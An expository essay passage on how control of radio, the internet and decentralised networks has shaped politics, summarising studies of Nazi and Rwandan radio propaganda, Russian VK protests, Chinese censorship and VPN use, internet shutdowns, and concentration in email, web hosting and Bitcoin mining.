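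Radio ownership was not random, so counties with many radios might also have been better at lobbying their governor. But wealth does not explain the result, because richer counties received less relief, other things being equal, and leaving income out of the calculation made the effect of radio look smaller. If radio did cause the difference, it probably also reduced relief in counties where few people could afford radios, because governors had limited funds.

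### Germany before and after January 1933

German radio had few stations from the start. In 1923 and 1924 the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters, and from 1926 a regulation kept politics off the air. That changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties campaigned for a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, began to broadcast political news and speeches that supported its own position. It kept the Nazis and the Communists almost entirely off the air.

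President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the office gave Hitler control of the radio. He had never been allowed to broadcast before, but he spoke on the air 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. All the other parties except the Nazis' coalition partner lost their access.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used differences in reception to measure how each kind of broadcasting affected the Nazi vote. They calculated the signal strength in more than 900 districts at each election from the location and power of every transmitter. Listeners had to pay a monthly fee, so the researchers could check their results against subscription records, and they found that more households subscribed where the signal was stronger. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with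 good and poor reception.

Germany is too flat for hills alone to provide the natural experiment, so much of the variation in signal strength came from distance to a transmitter. Transmitters stood in or near large cities, where people also had more newspapers and different politics. The researchers therefore compared districts within the same region and allowed for population, distance to a large city, occupations, religion, unemployment and votes cast in 1924, before most people could listen. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical. Signal strength had no significant effect on the Nazi vote that year, as one would expect if radio's influence came from its political content.

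To estimate the national effect, they multiplied the effect of each percentage point of radio subscription by the average level of subscription predicted from the signal:

September 1930: −0.217 × 18.76 ≈ −4.1 points

March 1933: 0.128 × 22.83 ≈ +2.9 points

| Election | Political broadcasts | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 2.6% | About the same |
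| September 1930 | For the Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The German case separates the effect of who controls a technology from the effect of the technology itself more cleanly than anything in the history of printing or the telephone. The end of press licensing in England, for example, took decades to have its full effect. In Germany, control changed in a day and the effects showed within five weeks, while the transmitters and the audience stayed almost the same. To check that the growth of the network did not explain the change, Adena and colleagues repeated the calculation with signal strength fixed at various dates between 1928 and 1933. Whichever date they used, radio reduced the growth of the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933.

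In those five weeks, the new government also suspended most civil liberties after a fire at the parliament building, arrested Communist leaders and let its supporters attack opponents' meetings. But this repression happened in districts with poor reception too, so it can explain the result only if it won the Nazis more votes where the signal was stronger. The estimates also changed little when the researchers allowed for local newspapers, cinemas and Hitler's in-person speeches.

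The effects were modest compared with the Nazis' overall rise. The party became the largest in July 1932 with very little help from radio, winning 37.3 per cent of the vote after only three radio appearances in the campaign, against 16 by government representatives. The 2.9 points in 1933 were about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. Adena and colleagues suggest that the first Nazi campaign was less persuasive than the Weimar broadcasts partly because it was short and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

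The Weimar and Nazi governments both used the radio against their opponents, which gives some support to the view that new controllers behave like old ones. But Weimar ministers mainly excluded two parties hostile to the republic, while the Nazis silenced nearly everybody and outlawed all other parties by that summer. A similar wish to keep rivals quiet had very different consequences, depending on who held power and what limits they accepted.

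### Where propaganda backfired

After winning power, the Nazis arranged the mass production of cheap receivers. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65 per cent in 1938. Fewer people could speak on air, however, and the government prosecuted those who tuned in to foreign stations.

Because elections no longer measured opinion, Adena and colleagues studied actions against Jews in which ordinary people took part. They counted letters attacking Jews sent to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and Jews deported before 1942, when deportation still depended largely on denunciations by neighbours. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had about 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. The study found no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials had organised.

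Radio's effect differed strikingly between cities. To find places with a long history of antisemitism, the researchers used records of massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In cities with such a massacre, radio's effect on deportations and letters was roughly three to four times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. The researchers found a similar pattern in where propaganda worked best when they used the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party instead, though that vote could not identify places without antisemitism.

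A record from nearly six centuries earlier is a rough guide to anybody's beliefs in 1937, and the number of listeners in each city in those years is unknown. But the reversal suggests that the broadcasts did more than tell people that the police would not punish them. That message might have had no effect in tolerant cities, but it should not have reduced hostility there. Adena and colleagues think that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false came to distrust the government that made them. Whoever controlled the transmitter chose what people heard, but how people responded depended partly on local traditions.

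### RTLM in Rwanda

In early 1994 Rwanda had two national radio stations: the government's Radio Rwanda and Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which hardliners from the Hutu majority had founded in 1993. RTLM's music, gossip and phone-in programmes soon made it the more popular. After the president's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994, extremists seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. RTLM became in effect their voice, urging listeners to kill Tutsis and making clear that the authorities would not punish those who did. At least 500,000 people died in about three months.

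Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much RTLM added to the violence. The station had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Because Rwanda is hilly, one village could have reception while a nearby one did not. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitters. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill blocked the signal, and were not linked to villages' population or distance from roads and towns.

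No reliable village-level count of deaths exists, so Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by prosecutions in the local courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide. About 77,000 people were accused of organised violence, mostly in militias, and 433,000 of acting as individuals. In the 1,065 villages studied, participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation greater. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 9.9 per cent of the total, to RTLM.

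Radio Rwanda used the same technology as RTLM but broadcast much less extreme material, and better reception of it had no significant effect on prosecutions. This suggests that RTLM's programmes, rather than access to radio itself, increased the violence. RTLM's effect was also weaker where more Hutus had been to primary school, possibly because people who could read had other sources of news.

RTLM increased militia violence even in villages that could not receive it. More people in a village joined militia attacks when more people in villages within ten kilometres had reception, but reception in villages farther away had no such effect. Militia leaders who heard the broadcasts probably recruited men in nearby villages, so a simple comparison of villages with and without reception would understate the station's influence. The study attributes the participation of roughly 22,000 militia members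 to RTLM. About 16,000 of them joined because of reception in neighbouring villages and 6,000 because of reception in their own. Reception in neighbouring villages did not similarly increase violence by individuals.

Errors in the coverage map could create a false spillover if reception next door were a better guide to a village's true reception than the village's own predicted figure. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that plausible errors would produce an apparent spillover about one-thirteenth the size of the one in the data. The political scientist Scott Straus's interviews with about 200 perpetrators also support the explanation. The perpetrators often described a core of local leaders and violent young men who went round recruiting others, and most said that radio was not the main reason they had joined.

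### Does coverage measure listening?

The German researchers had subscription records, but nobody knows how many people listened to RTLM in each Rwandan village. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that coverage is a poor substitute for this figure. About 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, while coverage reached only about 20 per cent of the population. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets, and some evidence suggests that Rwandans did the same. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member used to listen to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climb down to tell people the news.

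Danning also tested whether RTLM coverage helps to predict violence. Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict participation in the rest, repeating this with many different divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model correctly identified the one with more participants 64.4 per cent of the time. When coverage was left out of the model, the figure was 64.5 per cent, so including it made no real difference.

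This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that RTLM had no effect. A station responsible for a tenth of the participation could easily improve predictions very little, because villages differed in so many other ways. If people in villages without a signal listened too, that would also tend to make the estimate too low. Danning's more serious point is that the errors may not be random. In the decades before the genocide, the government had encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms. If the shape of the land influenced both where they settled and the predicted signal, the estimate could be too high or too low.

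Other research is mixed. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between coverage and the amount of killing, although her earlier work found that killing began sooner where coverage was better. Straus notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. RTLM probably increased the violence, especially by encouraging people who went on to recruit others, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than the German estimates.

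### What one-to-many broadcasting added

Radio let one person address a huge audience, including people who could not read. A station spent the same on a speech whether ten thousand or a million people within range tuned in, while a printer who wanted twice as many readers had to buy twice as much paper and deliver the extra copies. Listeners had no way to answer on the air.

This made a station far more valuable to capture than a press. The emperor would have needed to control printers in dozens of cities under different rulers to silence Luther, while Hitler's government needed to control only one broadcasting system. Franz von Papen's government had made this easier in the second half of 1932 by putting the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering every station to carry a daily hour for ministers' speeches. By 1934 the signal reached areas where 70 per cent of Germans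 lived. RTLM had only two transmitters and reached a much smaller share of Rwandans directly, but its listeners passed its message on to others.

American radio was harder for a government to take over, because it had two rival networks and hundreds of stations. Even so, a few speakers could reach much of the country. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that after Roosevelt described his new social policies in a 1935 broadcast, people in cities with more exposure to it spent more on durable goods. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who held no public office, used radio to oppose Roosevelt. The Cato Institute describes a study by Tianyi Wang that found lasting opposition to the New Deal in areas where a station carried Coughlin's programme in 1936.

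A system with few transmitters is also easier to shut down. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal during the genocide. The US Department of Defense estimated the cost at about $4 million. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the freedom of the press, and American officials decided against it. The station kept broadcasting until Tutsi-led rebels took power in July.

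## The internet, protest and censorship

A German who disliked what the radio broadcast in 1933 could switch it off, but could not answer back or find out how many neighbours felt the same. The internet made both easy. By the late 1990s, anyone with a computer and a telephone line could publish a page for readers in other countries, and a protest group could write to all its members at once for almost nothing. But companies still owned the cables and the machines, and the police could go to their offices to put pressure on them.

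### Early hopes and doubts

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included rules making some indecent speech online a crime. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) the same day in protest. He told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", and called the new social space naturally independent of them. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997. The ruling helped Barlow's cause but didn't support his theory, because American internet users were protected by a court and a constitution.

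The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued against this kind of optimism in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Software limits what people can do online, much as walls and locks do in a building, and the software's owners can rewrite it. The owners of a website that allows anonymous posts can start requiring a name and password, and a court can then find out who wrote what. Lessig expected commerce to push the internet in this direction, since sellers want to know who their customers are.

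Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments seldom need to chase individual users because they can put pressure on internet providers, search engines and banks inside their borders. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo called this technically impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify about 70 per cent of French visitors from their connections. Yahoo, which also had assets in France that the court could seize, removed the items.

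These doubts did little to change the mood of early 2011, when protesters in Tunisia and Egypt brought down presidents who had each ruled for more than twenty years. The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* describes a man in Cairo's Tahrir Square with a handwritten sign reading "Facebook: against every unjust". The writer Clay Shirky had argued in 2008 that people could now act together without an organisation directing them. But Malcolm Gladwell doubted that weak online friendships would persuade anybody to take serious risks. Evgeny Morozov warned in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that the police could also read protesters' pages and see at a glance who knew whom. Rebecca MacKinnon took a middle position in Cato Unbound's *Against Technological Determinism* in 2012. She thought the internet as it then stood favoured democracy, but that people could change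 its design until it no longer did.

If Shirky was right, places with more users of a social network should have more protests. Gladwell's argument implies little or no difference, and Morozov's implies that a network might even help a government prevent protests.

### Pavel Durov's fellow students

Cities where many people use social networks tend to be younger and better educated, so they might have more protests anyway. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used the early history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network, to get round this problem. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, just after he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students to join through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives at home then joined earlier than people elsewhere, and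 network effects kept VK more widely used in those cities. In 2011 VK still had more users in cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's time. It did not have more users in cities that had sent more students a few years earlier or later.

This gave the researchers a natural experiment. All but one city had fewer than 40 students in each of the five-year groups they compared, so whether a city sent six or nine in Durov's years was largely a matter of chance. It is hard to think of another reason why three extra students would affect a protest in their home town years later.

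The protests began in December 2011, after widespread fraud in a parliamentary election. Across 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg, a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had seen protests before the network existed, whether in the last years of the Soviet Union, in 1997–2002 or in 2005.

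*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports a mistake in the original calculation, which allowed for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg but used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right coordinates, the two distances are almost perfectly correlated, and including both makes the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use too weak to support any conclusion. The researchers therefore switched to driving distances and got estimates of about 4 percentage points and 18 per cent, close to the old ones.

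They have a reasonable case for this, because flying was difficult in Russia at the time and using only one of the original distances largely restores the link. But they chose the new measure after seeing what the plain correction did to their results. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 11 points, and a simple comparison of cities that ignores the student contacts gives only about half a point. Even with the plain correction, cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

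The evidence suggests that VK caused protests by helping people who were already angry to find one another, rather than by spreading news that turned people against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the government a larger share of the vote in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to it. Weeks before the election, people in those cities were less likely than people elsewhere to say they were ready to protest. VK also had a larger effect on protest in big cities, where it is harder to arrange a meeting by word of mouth.

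The researchers also compared cities with the same total number of users but a different split between VK and Facebook. Fewer people protested where users were more evenly divided, at least in the larger cities, although both networks carried plenty of news about the fraud. Telephone users were similarly divided in American towns with two unconnected telephone companies.

Having nearly everybody on one network therefore helped protesters, but it also helped the government, which had only one company to deal with. During the protests the Federal Security Service asked Durov to block opposition groups, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers. He refused, saying that users would move to foreign competitors. In 2014 he had to sell his shares, and then lost his job as chief executive after refusing to block the accounts of Ukrainian revolutionaries. By the end of 2021 companies linked to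 Gazprom, the state gas company, controlled VK, and the son of a senior Kremlin official ran it. In 2025 VK launched a messaging app called Max. The government required sellers to install Max on new phones and restricted calls on the rival apps WhatsApp and Telegram.

VK's basic functions had changed much less than its ownership, so this is another case where control mattered more than the technology. It is less clear-cut than the German radio case, because over the same years the government also imprisoned opponents and made unauthorised protest much riskier. Even in 2011 and 2012, when Durov was still in charge and VK made it easier to assemble a crowd, the protesters won no tangible concessions. After a rally in Moscow turned violent in May 2012, the authorities charged more than 30 activists.

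### Mobile internet and trust in government

Russia is only one case, and the protests there surprised its government. To look for a more general pattern, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, when 3G spread across much of the world. 3G networks were the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary people to watch videos and use social media on a phone. They reached different regions at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in opinion with changes in coverage.

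On average, people approved less of their government as 3G reached them. The effect appeared only where the government did not censor the internet, and was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television. This makes sense if people learned things online that they could not have learned before. One test was the Panama Papers, a huge 2016 leak about the offshore companies of politicians and rich people. The leak increased perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet improved people's opinion of the government in the few countries with the least corruption.

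The same equipment was thus associated with different outcomes under different rules, as one would expect if institutions matter. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments that censor the internet also tend to punish dissent, so people there may have been less willing to tell an interviewer what they thought. A government can also lose approval without losing power. In Europe, where voters could act on their disappointment, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread. Anti-establishment populists gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. This shifted power between politicians, though some of the winners had little interest in sharing it more widely.

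The 3G results seem to conflict with those from Russia, where VK did not turn people against the government. One likely explanation is that mobile internet gave people access to all kinds of websites, while VK mostly carried what its users posted. Mobile phones may also help people organise without changing their opinions. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei (2020) found that mobile phone coverage in Africa led to more protests mainly during economic downturns, when people already had something to protest about.

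### What Chinese censors delete

If the internet is dangerous to rulers because it helps people coordinate, a well-run censorship system should concentrate on stopping coordination. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in 2013. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. On average, about 13 per cent had. Harsh criticism of officials and policies often survived. Censors deleted far more of the posts about events that might bring crowds together, even if the posts supported the government. One such event was a rush to buy iodised salt after a rumour that it protected against radiation from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

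To check that the topics alone explained the pattern, the team later wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly varying whether the posts were about collective action and whether they criticised the state. They got much the same result. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) object that some of the surviving criticism was about policies the government had invited comments on, so censors may be less tolerant than they appear. The original posts also date from 2011, before the authorities started arresting popular bloggers in 2013 and China's highest court ruled that year that people could go to prison for a false post that others shared 500 times.

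Censors have a good reason to leave some criticism online. In a country without free elections or an independent press, leaders find it hard to know which local officials steal and which towns are close to rioting. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009–2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They found millions about protests and even more that accused officials of corruption. The posts helped predict where protests and strikes would happen and which officials would later face corruption charges. Morozov had worried that the police would read protesters' pages, and these results suggest that doing so was worthwhile. Posts that gave citizens a voice also let the central government watch provincial officials as well as the public, which could increase central control.

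King, Pan and Roberts (2017) used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office to estimate that people working for the Chinese government also write roughly 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts praise the country or its history, and few argue with critics. They often appear when a protest seems likely, which helps to change the subject.

People in China still used social media to protest despite censorship. A later study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that between 2009 and 2017, protests and strikes were more likely to spread between two cities when they communicated more on Weibo. Hardly any posts contained explicit instructions for organising, but people apparently learned from news of one protest that another might be possible. Censorship therefore seems to have weakened, but not removed, the kind of effect that VK had on protests in Russia.

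### Beijing students with free access

Deleting posts works only on websites inside China. The government blocks foreign ones with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall. At the time of Chen and Yang's study, *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), it blocked 161 of the world's thousand most popular websites and nine of the twenty leading news sites. But people could get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server abroad. Some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them at the start of the study. Only about 3 per cent of internet users in China regularly paid for one.

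Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already had a VPN and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a fast one, free for 18 months. They also spent four months encouraging a random two-thirds of the students to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent newsletters about blocked websites. In the next two, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The encouragement did not change the opinions of students who received it without a free VPN.

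Only 55 per cent of the students who received the VPN without encouragement ever activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated theirs within a week. Regular VPN users in the group without encouragement spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, around half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

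The quizzes changed what students read, while the newsletters had little effect. While the quizzes ran, students in the encouraged group who had activated the VPN read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across everyone with a free VPN, including those who never activated it. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. When the free VPN expired, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it, and 52 per cent intended to buy some form of uncensored access.

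Reading foreign news changed the students' opinions considerably. On seven questions about recent censored events, the encouraged students with a VPN got 0.9 more right than other students. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale, and they were more likely to say that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change. They also became more pessimistic about the economy, but their forecasts were not more accurate. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while other students expected about 3,364, and it ended the year at 3,307.

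These students were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate study abroad than students in the other groups, 21 per cent of whom had such plans. But they were no more likely to report joining a protest or voting for local representatives. Uncensored news did more to make them want to leave the country than to make them try to change it, and departures are a much smaller problem for a ruler than protests.

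### Demand and habit

Fear does not explain the students' lack of interest in foreign news well. They knew that the VPN company logged their activity, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the VPN at least once to look at pornography. A payment of $2.50 would not persuade many people to do something they thought might get them arrested. When Chen and Yang asked students directly whether they trusted the central government, 68.9 per cent expressed distrust. The figure was 69.7 per cent with a method that hid individual answers, so hardly any students seem to have been concealing their views.

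The students also knew about censorship, since fewer than 1 per cent said they had never heard of it. Chen and Yang think the students wrongly assumed that a foreign newspaper would add little to what they had already read at home, so they saw no reason to try one, which was the only way to discover their mistake. The quizzes gave them a reason by paying them to look. Afterwards the students rated foreign news as more valuable and more trustworthy, and were willing to pay about a third more for a VPN.

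Chen and Yang acknowledge that the students might also have continued out of habit after two months. The browsing records suggest that both explanations are partly right. The number of students who visited the *New York Times* regularly stayed fairly steady from week to week, which is consistent with habit. But they read for more than twice as long as usual when the Panama Papers came out, and again when Donald Trump took a call from Taiwan's president, so they also went there to learn things that Chinese media left out.

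The Chinese government can therefore leave the Firewall somewhat leaky. Foreign companies need VPNs to do business, and a total ban would annoy people who want them for work or entertainment. As long as few people look for political news, the leaks do little harm. Chen and Yang calculated that giving every student free access would not change this, partly because news travelled slowly between friends. If a student read about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. But if every student also received the encouragement, enough of them would seek out foreign news to inform nearly all the rest.

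That calculation assumes that the government would do nothing in response, which is unlikely. The participants also attended elite universities, so other citizens might react differently. Wang and Westwood, in *What Chinese Internet Users “Like” to Read*, found that people's choice of news in a survey experiment depended on the topic and on how nationalistic they were. The Beijing students may have been unusually willing to read an American newspaper. Lack of interest in foreign news is not unique to China, and the Beijing experiment cannot show how much of it censorship caused.

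Preference for the familiar can also work against a censor. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that many users got VPNs to keep using it. Once over the Firewall, they visited other blocked sites and came across political material they had never looked for. A crisis can have a similar effect. Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues (2022) found that more people in China got round the Firewall as Covid-19 spread in early 2020, and also read about older forbidden subjects. The motive in these cases was much the same as in the Beijing experiment. People mostly stay with the websites they know, so a government loses less by blocking a service before they get used to it.

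### Shutdowns

A government without anything like the Great Firewall can still order internet providers to switch off. Egypt did this on the night of 27 January 2011. The country had few large providers, all of which needed government licences, and most of it went offline within hours. The shutdown lasted five days and cost an estimated $90 million. President Hosni Mubarak resigned just over two weeks after it started. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that the shutdown made the unrest worse, because people who could no longer follow events on a screen went out to see for themselves and gathered in many places besides Tahrir Square.

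Other governments copied the method anyway. Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns, counted 196 in 25 countries in 2018 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Better reporting probably accounts for some of the rise, and a few hours without mobile data in one Indian district counts the same as a national blackout. India is an electoral democracy, but it had 84 of the shutdowns in 2024, almost as many as Myanmar's 85. Elections evidently do not protect people from shutdowns when local officials can order them easily.

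Cutting off the internet also deprives the police of information. Anita Gohdes found that in the Syrian civil war, government forces killed people more selectively in areas with better internet access and more indiscriminately where they had cut it. This fits the evidence from China that a connected population is easier to watch. A government that can monitor and delete posts, increasingly with the help of AI, has less need for a shutdown, and resorting to one may be a sign that its other controls have failed.

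The internet may have become less dangerous to rulers as they have learned how to respond to it. Enikolopov and colleagues (2023) caution that their VK results may not apply elsewhere, because the Russian government had no time to prepare in 2011 and other governments now know what to expect. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, reported in 2025 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that 65 per cent of non-violent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010. Social media may partly explain the decline. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that movements used to spend months building an organisation before they could gather a large crowd, and that this gave them leaders who could negotiate and change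 tactics. A movement that gathers a crowd in a week may lack such an organisation. Chenoweth's figures don't show how much of the decline is due to this rather than to better policing or the kinds of governments that protesters now face.

Recent uprisings show that rulers who restrict the internet can still lose power. Bangladesh cut off the internet for several days in July 2024 during student protests. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled on 5 August, after the army made clear it would not fire on crowds to enforce a curfew. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, for failing to register with it. Young people already angry about corruption protested in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people on the first day. The government lifted the ban that night and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters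 then used Discord, a chat service designed for video game players, to debate who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office that week.

Iran's government had prepared more thoroughly. It had spent years building a domestic network that could keep banks and official services running without the outside world. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests over the collapse of the currency, it cut nearly all other connections. Security forces killed thousands of people while Iranians abroad could not reach their relatives by phone, and within weeks the streets were largely quiet. Protesters in Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran had used similar phones and apps, but only Iran's security forces kept defending the government.

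## Networks designed to have no central controller

Whoever bought the company behind VKontakte gained control of the whole network. Some engineers have tried to build networks that do not depend on any one company. Email, the web, Bitcoin and social networks such as Mastodon all let anybody run part of the system without asking permission. None has a single controller, but a few organisations have become much more important in each than the designers intended.

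### Email and the web

Email uses open protocols, published rules that any programmer can follow for free. When somebody at a small firm emails a friend, the firm's mail server looks up which server receives mail for the friend's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, and passes the message on. The two servers can have different owners and run different software.

In 2016, 44.6 per cent of the top million domains that had email ran their own mail server. By July 2026 only 22.4 per cent did, according to Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs. Google received the mail for 21.8 per cent of the domains, Microsoft for 16.8 per cent, and Proofpoint, the next named provider, for 1.9 per cent. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the services behind websites of all sizes, put Gmail at 17.4 per cent and Microsoft at 13.5 per cent. Both counts probably understate how many people depend on Google, because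 they treat gmail.com, which has well over a billion users, as a single domain.

Spam is part of the reason. Nottingham describes how defences against it made a mail server much harder to run, and how each large provider applies its own tests to incoming mail. If Google's filters wrongly reject a small server's messages, its users lose touch with many of their correspondents and its owner can do little about it, whereas few of Google's customers would notice if the small server rejected Google's mail. Since February 2024 Google has also required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove where the messages come from, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. These rules reduce spam, but they also mean two companies now set conditions for using a system that neither owns.

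The web looks less concentrated if we count the companies that rent out space for websites. According to W3Techs, the largest in August 2026 were Shopify with 5.3 per cent of all sites, Hostinger with 5.0 per cent and Amazon with 4.5 per cent. But many sites also use a content delivery network, which passes pages to readers and blocks attacks. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, looked up the internet addresses of the million most popular sites. Of the addresses they could match to an owner, 40.0 per cent belonged to Cloudflare, the best-known of these networks, and 16.9 per cent to Amazon. These are not exact shares of websites, because some sites have several addresses.

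Cloudflare is especially common among less popular sites, probably because it has free and cheap plans. The free plans have bot detection on by default. When Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites with four kinds of automated browser, 37 per cent of the sites on Cloudflare blocked at least one of them. On Amazon, where owners must choose and pay for this protection, 16 per cent did. Owners can change the setting, and many are glad to keep bots out, but one company's default still affects who can read many sites that belong to other people.

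Concentration also varies a great deal between countries. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) measured it in 150 countries and found that regional providers in many of them rivalled the largest global ones. Local companies, languages and laws probably explain these differences, since the web's protocols are the same everywhere.

### Bitcoin miners and their pools

Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in 2009, lets people send money without a bank. Thousands of computers called nodes keep copies of the ledger and check every new entry against the rules. Other computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and compete to add it to the ledger. To win, a miner has to find a number that, when combined with the block's contents in a standard formula, gives a result below a certain target. Miners can only find one by guessing, and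 each guess has the same small chance of winning. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a miner wins roughly every ten minutes. Since April 2024 the winner has received 3.125 new bitcoins, plus fees.

The guessing solves a problem that affects any network open to strangers. One person can easily open a million accounts, so the network cannot give each person one vote. Guessing uses electricity, which nobody can fake, so influence over the ledger depends on computing power instead of the number of accounts. This makes cheating expensive, but it also gives more influence to people who can afford more machines.

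Suppose a miner owns about ten modern machines, which give her 1/525,600 of the network's computing power. The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so she wins one block every ten years on average. Her average income, ignoring fees, is 0.3125 bitcoins a year. But she has a 90 per cent chance of earning nothing in any given year and a 37 per cent chance of earning nothing in ten years, and she has to pay for electricity every month.

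She can instead join a pool, whose members guess together and divide the rewards according to how much work each has done. Members prove their work by sending the operator their near misses, which turn up at a predictable rate. If she or her pool expects to win *N* blocks a year, the standard deviation of her yearly income, as a fraction of the average, is

1/√*N*

| How she mines | Blocks expected per year | Her average income (bitcoins) | Standard deviation (bitcoins) |
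|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1 | 0.3125 | 0.99 |
| In a pool with 0.1% of the network | 53 | 0.3125 | 0.043 |
| In a pool with 20% of the network | 10,512 | 0.3125 | 0.003 |

A miner who joins a pool earns the same on average, minus the operator's fee, but receives small, regular payments instead of rare, large ones. Even a very small pool provides most of that benefit, so risk explains why pools exist better than it explains why a few are so big. Another reason for their size is that many miners want a fixed payment for each unit of work, whether or not the pool wins any blocks that day. An operator needs large reserves to offer this, especially if the pool is small and its luck varies a lot.

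In 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, mined about 30 and 19 per cent of blocks. The true concentration was probably higher. A developer known as b10c noticed that several smaller pools were sending their members the same lists of payments as AntPool, which suggests that AntPool was compiling the lists for them. Counting AntPool and these smaller pools as one, b10c estimated that six pools mined more than 95 per cent of blocks.

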